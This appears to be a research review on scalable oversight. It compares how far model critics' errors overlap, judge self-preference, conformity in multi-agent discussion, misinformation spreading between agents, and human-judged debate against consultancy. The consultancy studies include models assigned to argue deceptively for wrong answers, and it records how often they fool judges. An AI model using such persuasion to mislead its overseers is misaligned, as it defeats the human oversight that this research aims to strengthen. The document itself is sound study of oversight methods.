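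The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller ones. That does not by itself make a small model a good critic of a large one, because the smaller models were right only 66 per cent of the time. Suppose a critic objects whenever it prefers the other response. With these average figures, a leading model judging 1,000 pairs would make about 80 errors, and the two kinds of critic would do roughly as follows.

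| Critic | Errors it objects to | Correct judgements it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 32 of 80 | 32 of 920 |
| A smaller open-weight model | 44 of 80 | 304 of 920 |

The smaller model would catch more errors, but seven of every eight objections would be wrong. Low error correlation is therefore useful only if the critic is also accurate or the judge can easily check its objections. In the sorting example, the judge can rule out a false alarm by running the program once, whereas a false alarm about a long medical argument could take an expert an afternoon to check.

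Combining large and small models had mixed results. The six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were worth 1.9 votes, and adding the five smaller ones raised this to 3.8. On the 400 pairs, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone. On a second set of 300 pairs, all eleven together did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

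### Why model judges favour similar models

Earlier researchers had found that language models rate their own outputs too highly, which is known as self-preference. The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges, which marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

One judge, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, wrongly ranked a much smaller Qwen model above a large Llama model made by Meta. It marked 71 per cent of the small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of the Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

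The bias also extended to models outside the judge's own family. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. A judge with no answer key relies on its own beliefs, so it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself and rejects right answers it disagrees with. As a result, the judges they studied overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the judge is usually less capable than the model it judges.

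In a debate, a critic could therefore find an error that the author missed and still lose because the judge shares the author's belief.

### A second review by a different model

All these measurements come from models that answer the same question or rate the same answers. A critic's task is different, since a critic may recognise a mistake in someone else's work that it would have made itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested critics on 30 documents in Korean, divided equally between computer code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. Song compared ten kinds of review over 900 sessions, using Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models.

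One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 per cent). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7 per cent). The difference was statistically significant.

The two models tended to find the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, for a total of 85 different errors. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 24 and found about 96 in total. Their overlap was still smaller than the usual overlap between two sessions with the same model.

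GPT-5.4 also found more errors on its own than Claude did, so the mixed pair may have done better because it included a stronger reviewer. Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, using the 145 errors for which all the sessions had worked. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of independence from that of capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than a fresh Claude session, even though it came from a different developer.

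The best critic may depend on the material. Claude did better than any other model on code, counting both the errors it found and its false alarms. On the tutorials, every review by a different model did better than every review by Claude. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

Different training also caused some false alarms. In 136 cases, a reviewer from another developer objected that a feature or tool in the document did not exist, possibly because the reviewer's training had not covered it. A judge would have to look up whether each one exists.

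Song's paper is a single-author preprint, and its data have problems that Song describes in detail. After an audit of the records, Song excluded one run of 30 same-model reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song also excluded 14 failed sessions. A program decided whether a review had found an error, partly by matching Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found.

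Another limitation is that Claude apparently planted the errors on request, so they were not its own false beliefs. The experiment shows how well models notice faults in a document, but it provides little evidence about the case at the start of this section, in which the author and the critic believe the same wrong thing.

### An auditor from another family

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, studied mistakes that models made unprompted. They gave models 300 real claims, each with a packet of evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

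In one of their procedures, an auditor acts as the critic. Two models propose quotations from the packet for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. The auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what the proposer thought it showed. The program counts a quotation only if the auditor interprets it the same way as the proposer, and gives no verdict if no quotation qualifies.

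In one test, the packet contained only passages about other claims, so the right response was to give no verdict on the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Two copies of a small Qwen model quoted a passage that mentioned an unrelated prank website, React 365, as refuting the claim. A third copy, acting as auditor, agreed, and the procedure declared the claim refuted. When a larger Qwen model was the auditor, it found no connection between the passage and the claim, and the procedure gave no verdict.

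Pavlíček and colleagues expected an auditor from a different model family to be more independent. They had the larger Qwen model propose quotations and compared two auditors: the same Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size, made by Google. On claims that the Qwen model had judged wrongly when working alone, the procedure got 24 of 52 verdicts wrong (46%) with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 (54%) with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that changing the family helped.

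Part of the reason is that the two larger models made very similar errors when each judged the claims alone. They were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Many of these shared errors may have been disagreements about the standard of proof. For example, one claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. Both larger models called the evidence insufficient, as their instructions arguably required, while the small Qwen model and the human fact-checkers accepted the claim.

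The small model was right on 186 of the 300 claims and the larger Qwen model on 156, mainly because the larger one so often declined to decide. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the instructions with the small model, so different wording might have helped the larger ones. If the author and the critic are both stricter than the people who set the reference answers, the remedy would be to state the standard of proof more clearly, because replacing one strict critic with another will not change the result.

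### Family, size and capability

The evidence in *SynthAVE*, an Amazon study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), looks more favourable to using different models. Seven models from different developers checked whether product descriptions supported statements about the products, such as that a laptop stand was silver. Each model used three prompts, which made 21 judges. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across different families.

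But each family was a single model run with its three prompts, so the 0.53 measures how closely a model resembles itself when its instructions change. It doesn't show whether two models from the same developer share more errors than two from different developers. The other studies allow that comparison.

| Study | Systems compared | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | One model with different prompts | 0.53 |
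| | Models from different developers | 0.34 |
| Kohli | Different models from one developer | 0.44 |
| | Models from different developers | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three Gemini models | 0.40 |
| | Leading models from different developers | 0.42 |
| | A leading model and a smaller open-weight one | 0.07 |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | A small and a larger Qwen model | 0.52 |
| | A larger Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size | 0.78 |

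The tasks differ, and Pavlíček and colleagues used a slightly different measure, so the figures are comparable only within each study. The results suggest that a different model is usually more independent than the same model with a new prompt, and that choosing one from another developer adds little independence. Differences in size or capability seem to matter more, although they often come with differences in accuracy.

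Using different models still helped in the Amazon study. A vote of three models with one prompt each was right 91.8 per cent of the time on average, against 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts. All 21 judges together reached about 95 per cent, even though their errors were so correlated that they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

Unanimous votes were also more trustworthy than in Kohli's experiment, where about 9 per cent were wrong. A human expert at Amazon reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts that matched the dataset's original labels and overturned none. The task may have been easier, but the judges also had a firmer shared standard. They could check the product description to see whether the stand is silver, while whether one sentence contradicts another is more often a matter of interpretation.

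### Choosing a critic

The data support choosing a critic by the errors it makes rather than by the company that built it. A developer could test several critics on answers that experts have marked. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. The developer's results will apply only to similar questions, and the test would have to be repeated when either the critic or the model it checks changes.

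A critic's capability should count at least as much as its difference from the model it is checking. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested fifteen models as both authors and verifiers of answers to mathematical, factual and reasoning problems. How well a model verified answers depended on how well it could solve the problems itself, and stronger authors' errors were much harder to detect. If a copy of the author is the only critic capable enough to follow the work, it may be a better choice than a weaker model with different blind spots.

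All these studies tested whether the critic should be a different model, but hardly any varied the information the critic had. Song used fresh sessions to hide the original conversation from Claude, which made no significant difference, but this gave the critic less information than the author, not additional evidence. If every model reads the same misleading source, a critic with a second source may be more useful than a critic with different weights. None of the studies rewarded critics for finding faults, as debate training would.

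Models that make different errors may still not stay independent, because they tend to conform to answers they see. The Amazon judges voted without reading one another's verdicts, unlike participants in a group discussion.

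## What happens when models read one another's answers and revise their own

Suppose three copies of a model work out 17 × 6 + 8 separately. Two get 110, and the third multiplies wrong and gets 118. Each copy is then shown the other two solutions and told to treat them as advice and give an updated answer. The third copy may correct its mistake, but the other two may also adopt the wrong answer. After two or three rounds, the copies vote on the answer.

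Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that models such as ChatGPT gave more factual answers and reasoned better when they read one another's answers and revised their own. Later researchers asked whether the improvement came from the discussion or just from picking the most common of several answers.

No copy gains anything by pointing out the mistake, and nobody checks the multiplication. The vote only counts how many copies give each answer, so a correct calculation counts for no more than a guess.

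### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared groups' votes before and after discussion and proposed a mathematical model to explain the results. In their model, each copy gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When a copy reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds 1 to each answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

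Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. After the copies answer, each adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it. If three copies are right, which is the average result, the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance stays at 60 per cent. If four are right, the weights become 10 and 5, and the chance rises to 67 per cent. If only two are right, it falls to 53 per cent. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the chance is still 60 per cent. This makes it a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

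Voting does improve accuracy. If five copies each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote taken before they read one another's answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one round of discussion, the figure would fall to 67.5 per cent, because discussion makes the copies' chances of being right rise and fall together.

The theorem assumes that the models are identical copies, that they all read one another's answers, and that they count those answers while ignoring the reasons for them. A model that could tell good arguments from bad ones would move towards the truth on average. Only experiments can show whether language models do this.

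Choi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of the same model on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and everyday knowledge. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right 72.1 per cent of the time. Taking a vote among five copies raised this to 76.9 per cent, while the best form of discussion raised it to 73.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9. The members' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts.

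The theory doesn't obviously explain the arithmetic results, where discussion seems to have made Qwen's answers worse rather than merely failing to improve them. Qwen's first vote was right 99 per cent of the time, but this fell to 76 per cent after two rounds of discussion and 67 per cent after three. A single copy working alone scored 81 per cent.

When Choi and colleagues prevented copies from changing answers that were already right, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9 per cent. This method requires an answer key, so they also tried one that doesn't, in which copies kept any answer that matched the majority. It scored 76.3 per cent after two rounds, which was better than ordinary discussion but no better than the first vote.

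Other results favor discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared a discussion among three copies of a model with a vote among five, using seven sets of text questions. Discussion did better for four of the five models tested, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. These gains are small, and discussion requires the models to process much more text, but the results suggest that it is sometimes useful.

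### How groups lose correct answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading incorrect reasoning and tended to agree with a flawed argument instead of challenging it.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, all ten groups were less accurate after discussion than in their first vote, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, seven of the ten did worse, and one fell from 40 to 28 per cent. But on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, six of the ten improved.

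A shared standard might explain this pattern. Models can check one another's arithmetic, but no calculation can settle a CommonsenseQA question such as whether a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" or "falling apart". However, Choi and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen. Discussion raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 83.0 to 85.7 per cent and lowered it most in arithmetic. Sharing the rules of arithmetic is apparently not enough if the models don't use them to check one another.

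Models may also improve an answer simply by looking at it again. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) therefore compared discussion with self-correction. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. Before revising, each copy in the discussion groups read the other nine answers, while each copy in the self-correction groups saw only its own previous answer. All groups voted at the end. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school mathematics problems, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and accounting.

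The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the final round, both for the average copy and for the group's vote.

| Model and task | Discussion: average copy | Discussion: vote | Self-correction: average copy | Self-correction: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4 | 20.7 | 37.3 | 48.3 |
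| Qwen, hard MMLU | 59.9 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama, hard MMLU | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |
| Ministral, hard MMLU | 59.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 65.3 |

The vote was less accurate after discussion in all six cases, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Discussion also used two to three times as much text.

In three of the six cases, the average copy did better after discussion than after self-correction, but the vote did worse. On GSM-Hard, for example, the vote scored 7.0 points higher than the average Qwen copy after self-correction, but only 2.7 points higher after discussion. More of the copies were wrong on the same questions after discussion, so the vote could correct fewer mistakes.

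Ministral's results on GSM-Hard differed because the copies themselves became much less accurate. In the final round, copies with a correct answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time, while copies with a wrong answer corrected it only 11 per cent of the time. In 100 of 300 trials, self-correction produced the right answer and discussion produced the wrong one. In 56 of those, most of the copies had been right before they read one another's answers.

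Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to conformity. They report that Qwen copies adopted the group's most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time on the hard MMLU questions. This probably overstates the effect, because on average 87 per cent of the copies already agreed before the discussion began. Their other control gives stronger evidence, since the Qwen copies' vote on GSM-Hard was right 63.2 per cent of the time when they read solutions to unrelated problems, compared with 58.8 per cent when they read solutions to the problem they were working on.

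It is unclear how far these results apply to more capable models. A Qwen model more than four times as large also did worse on GSM-Hard with discussion, scoring 58.6 per cent against 63.0 per cent without it. But a small model that reasons at length before answering scored 90 per cent on the hard MMLU questions after discussion and 87 per cent after self-correction. That test had only 100 questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

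### One misinformed member

In the groups described above, all members had the same information. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, instead gave some members of a group a false passage that supported a wrong answer. Nobody told the models to deceive one another. Each group had three copies of the same model (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) and answered factual questions, moral questions, and puzzles about which of two words completes a sentence. In a comparison group, three copies received the same passages but voted without discussion.

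When one copy had read the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than voting separately, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Two copies can outvote a misinformed third if they never see its answer, but in a discussion the third may persuade one of them.

Discussion did beat voting for GLM and GPT-OSS when two or all three copies had read the false passage. It was up to 24 points more accurate, or up to 29 if the group took the last speaker's answer instead of voting. Llama's results were mixed, and on the sentence puzzles discussion was about 7 points less accurate than the separate vote. When most of the first answers are wrong, revising them can do little harm. Even so, groups in which every copy had read the false passage ended up 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single copy that had not. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other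 models had confirmed were misleading, so milder misinformation would probably do less damage.

The misinformed copy disagreed with the others far more often than an uninformed copy did, which gave it more chances to convert them. In any one disagreement, the other copy was no more likely to switch than if it had disagreed with an uninformed copy. Others adopted the misinformed copy's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 per cent of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17 per cent).

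True information appeared to spread further than false information. On the sentence puzzles, giving one copy a helpful true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the improvement that came from giving it to all three, while giving one copy a false passage produced only 25 to 28 per cent of the corresponding harm. Simple majority voting would produce a similar difference, so the result does not by itself support the central claim of AI debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If uninformed copies are right 80 per cent of the time, replacing one of three with a copy that is always right gives 62 per cent of the possible gain, while replacing one with a copy that is always wrong does 29 per cent of the possible harm. The copy with the right answer needs only one of the other two to agree, and they are usually right.

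Becker and colleagues also took groups with one misinformed member and added a critic that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. The critic changed 2 to 25 per cent of final answers but never raised accuracy, and for two of the models it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 or 8 points. They suggest that the critic came too late, after the members had stated their solutions. A sentence in the instructions warning that the extra information might be unreliable worked better. It raised the vote's accuracy by up to 18 points when all three copies had read the false passage.

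### Mixing different models

Most experiments with groups of different models have had disappointing results, though one might expect such groups to do better if identical copies reinforce one another's mistakes. Measurements of error correlation also suggest that different models are less independent than one might hope.

Li and colleagues formed groups of three from different models of about the same size. On text questions, the mixed groups scored 72.9 per cent after discussion, the same as the best group of identical copies. On questions with images, they scored 61.9 per cent, while the best group of copies scored 62.6. The worst groups of copies scored only 63.6 per cent on text and 29.3 per cent on images. Mixing models is therefore a sensible precaution when it isn't clear which is best, but someone who knows the best model could do just as well with copies of it.

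They also examined 100 failed discussions by hand. In 65, the members had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, a member had raised the right answer but the group had not chosen it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tried two mixed teams, each with five copies of one model and five of another. The table gives the percentage of correct votes.

| Team and task | Mixed team, discussion | Mixed team, self-correction | Better of the two models alone, discussion |
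|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7 | 35.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen and Llama, hard MMLU | 48.3 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0 | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| Llama and Ministral, hard MMLU | 48.0 | 54.5 | 62.0 |

Llama and Ministral gained a great deal from discussing the mathematics questions in GSM-Hard. The share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly rose from 54 to 67 per cent after discussion, so the team found some answers that no member had started with, as advocates of group discussion hope. But the result comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the same team did worse with discussion on MMLU. The experiment does not explain why these two models helped each other with mathematics, so a developer could not have predicted which pair to choose.

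### Varied first answers and stated confidence

Under the martingale argument, discussion could still help if the group starts with better answers, or if its members give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried both in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026).

One way to improve the starting point is to collect more answers than the debate needs and keep a selection with as many different ones as possible. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets 12 seven times, 15 twice and 18 once. A group of three would then start with 12, 15 and 18. This makes it more likely that some member starts with the right answer, but it discards the fact that seven attempts agreed on 12, and such agreement is often good evidence that an answer is right.

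Zhu and colleagues prove that this selection cannot lower the chance of success, assuming that a group does at least as well when it starts with more distinct answers. This assumption is plausible for hard questions, where the most common answer is often wrong, but less so for easy ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that discussion works better on harder sets of questions, where the first answers vary more anyway.

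They also train models to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take account of one another's scores. In the earlier example, three copies out of five gave the right answer and the chance of being right stayed at 60 per cent. If confidence made each right answer count as 1.5 and each wrong one as 0.5, the weights would become 10.5 and 5, and the discussion itself would raise the chance of being right to 68 per cent.

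This works only if models are more confident when they are right, and without special training they barely are. When Bertalanič and Fortuna asked Qwen copies for their confidence on GSM-Hard, the average was 99.1 out of 100 for right answers and 97.6 for wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat ordinary discussion and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. Their confidence training rewards models for being right, so it needs questions with known answers, an outside standard that ordinary discussion lacks. The trained confidence scores might be less reliable on questions that nobody can check, the ones that matter most for scalable oversight.

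### Answering before reading

A developer can avoid some of these losses by recording each model's answer before it sees the others'. The models can then discuss the question without erasing the first vote or the minority answers. On the hard MMLU questions, at least one of the ten Llama copies had the right answer 69 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 89 per cent after self-correction. Some of the extra right answers after self-correction were probably lucky guesses among four options, but if no copy still gives the right answer, a judge can't consider it.

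The first answers also show where the models disagreed, and so which points need checking. Agreement after a discussion is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. On the same questions, an average of 90 per cent of the Qwen copies agreed by the end, but their vote was right only 61 per cent of the time.

A critic could work out its own answer before reading the author's. If the two answers match, the critic's answer counts as a second opinion to the extent that the critic and the author make different errors. If the critic changes its answer after reading the author's reasoning, a judge who has the critic's answers from before and after can ask why it changed. None of these experiments tested this procedure in a judged debate.

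Having models answer before they read one another's answers does not help with mistakes they already share, and the groups with a misinformed majority did better when they reconsidered. So it makes sense to keep both the first vote and the later one. But if the two votes differ, a discussion group has no judge to decide which to believe.

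## Debates and critiques put before people

A test of judged debate needs a judge who knows less about the question than the debaters do. Researchers can create that gap without a superhuman AI by asking about a story that only the debaters have read. Most early experiments with human judges took questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The judge chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

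### Arguing about a story

The earliest results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story, and paid them a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. Each argument came with up to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, could also look at the story for up to 90 seconds. They answered some questions with the arguments and quotations, some with the quotations alone and some with neither. They did worst with neither and best with the quotations alone, so the arguments seem to have added nothing.

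Those writers had worked separately and could not answer each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges picked the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time with quotations alone, and 72.2 per cent of the time when they also saw arguments and rebuttals. The difference could be due to chance, but the result does not suggest that the debates helped.

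One of the questions was about the main concern of an alien ship. In both answers, the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed, but the recipients were its masters in one and bounty hunters in the other. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One argued that bounty hunters typically make such demands. The other replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, so a judge who hasn't read the story has to infer it from the opponent's failure to quote a mention of them.

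Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023, when they hid the story from the judge completely. Their debaters were people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after consultancy, in which only one person argued. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies lasted 4.

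Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. How debate compares with consultancy therefore depends on how well the consultant deceives.

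In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the judge stronger AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Judges who only read a finished transcript did as well as those who could question the debaters.

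### What the quotations contribute

In both successful experiments, a program marked verbatim quotations, which served as shared evidence. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only the marked quotations, and limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

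Some of the gain may therefore come from retrieval. The debaters know the story and find the few sentences that matter, and the judge might do almost as well with those sentences alone. Judges did so in the 2022 experiments, although they could also glance at the story. An experimenter could test whether this holds when the story is hidden by showing judges both sides' quotations without the arguments.

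An opponent evidently improves the choice of quotations. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed 5.8 per cent of the story on average and pairs of debaters 3.5 per cent, yet judges were right more often with the debaters. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract a key passage from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote such a passage even if the dishonest debater leaves it out.

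This depends on how well the honest side argues. Michael and colleagues traced 46 per cent of the wrongly judged debates partly to an honest debater who hadn't made good use of the available evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of mistakes, usually because the debater had chosen quotations badly. Judges also made errors. A quarter of the wrongly judged debates had ended after a single round, before either side could reply.

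The debaters' only advantage over the judge in these experiments was that they had read text she had not. Finding a decisive sentence in a document is useful, and the judge could usually understand the sentence once she saw it. But a layperson may understand an engineer's calculation no better after someone points to the faulty line.

Verified quotations also don't determine what counts as the right answer. Some QuALITY questions are ambiguous or have a dubious answer key, so Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. The debaters then argued partly about what the writer had in mind. Someone who asks an AI system an ambiguous question has no such writer to appeal to. The right reading depends on her purposes, and a debater could talk her into a reading that supports its answer but doesn't serve those purposes.

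### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have opinions about matters they might ask an AI system about, but rarely about a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, given relevant sources, argued for and against each claim over three rounds.

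Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With consultancy, where people heard only one side, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Those who started with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one gave up their answer about half the time. Among people with mainstream views, 23 per cent of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

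For the sceptics, the small advantage of debate over consultancy could be due to chance. The experiment is also a weaker test of stubborn beliefs than it looks. In the debate sessions, sceptics initially got 62.0 per cent of the claims right and the others 64.2 per cent, so a person's general attitude to COVID-19 was a poor guide to which specific claims they would get wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and her colleagues linked people's general beliefs about a topic to their beliefs about specific claims. They chose ten scientific and technological topics and wrote ten pairs of claims about each, with one true and one false claim in every pair. For supersonic aircraft, they first asked whether anyone had built planes that reliably fly faster than sound. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the first claim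 was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the second was that it paid for exploratory research but gave up because such flights were not viable. People who think no one has built reliable supersonic planes will tend to prefer the second claim. Across the human experiments, people's general and specific beliefs matched about two-thirds of the time.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims in three rounds of at most 100 words each. In the supersonic debate, one copy pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The other answered that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The judges had no hidden text to check quotations against, and the researchers told them not to look anything up, so they had to rely on what they already knew and on which account was more coherent.

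Of the 507 people in the experiments, 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, with 19 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

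The 92 had started unusually low, and their final accuracy was only nine points above that of the consultancy group, a gap that chance could produce in groups of this size. Two further groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points among 127 people and by 3.8 points among 105, and neither change was statistically significant. Across all three groups, however, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 away from it. Chance is unlikely to explain that rise, though the real gain is probably nearer ten points than sixteen.

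Most people who started with a false general belief still chose the wrong specific claim after the debate. Of the 45 such people in the first group, 20 per cent chose the right claim before the debate and 44 per cent did so afterwards.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helps people answer related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the figure is close to that for people who answered the debated question. But the result is too close to 50 per cent to rule out guessing.

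The table sets these results beside the reading experiments. It gives the percentage of right answers from human judges.

| Study | Who argued | Without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50 | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50 | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 88 | 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63 before debate, 61 before consultancy | 70 | 60 |
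| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41 before debate, 51 before consultancy | 58 | 49 |

The gains were largest when judges had access to verified quotations and held no prior opinion, but the studies differ in too many other ways to say how much each factor mattered. Still, it would be a mistake to expect 88 per cent accuracy from debate on a public controversy.

### Several judges

Carro and colleagues then sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The groups' majority answers were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The weighted vote was the most accurate arrangement they tried with people, but after the debate it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72.

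The members of these groups never met, which probably helped. If three people are each right 58.6 per cent of the time, like the 324 above, and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right 62.8 per cent of the time, which is almost the same as the observed figure. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent in groups of two to four people.

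The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Most of the AI judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled by it.

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels, after instructing some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. Judges in the minority often gave way to the majority. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members of a minority with the true belief abandoned the right answer in 25.8 per cent of cases, while those with the false belief switched to it in only 17.7 per cent. On panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent.

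On panels that mixed models from different companies, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, those in the minority abandoned the right answer in 11.1 per cent of cases and adopted it in 27.8 per cent. With three judges, the reversal was small enough to be due to chance. The judges on mixed panels were also instructed to play people of different backgrounds, so the mixture of models may not be what helped. The false beliefs were also given as instructions, so a judge that keeps one may just be following instructions.

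### Assigned sides

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the debaters their sides, so the debaters were devil's advocates. AI debaters were usually two copies of one model. In Carro and colleagues' study, the copies were hardly independent. They had the same weights and the same information, and because there was no training, neither was rewarded for winning. They differed only in their instructions, but people's judgements still improved.

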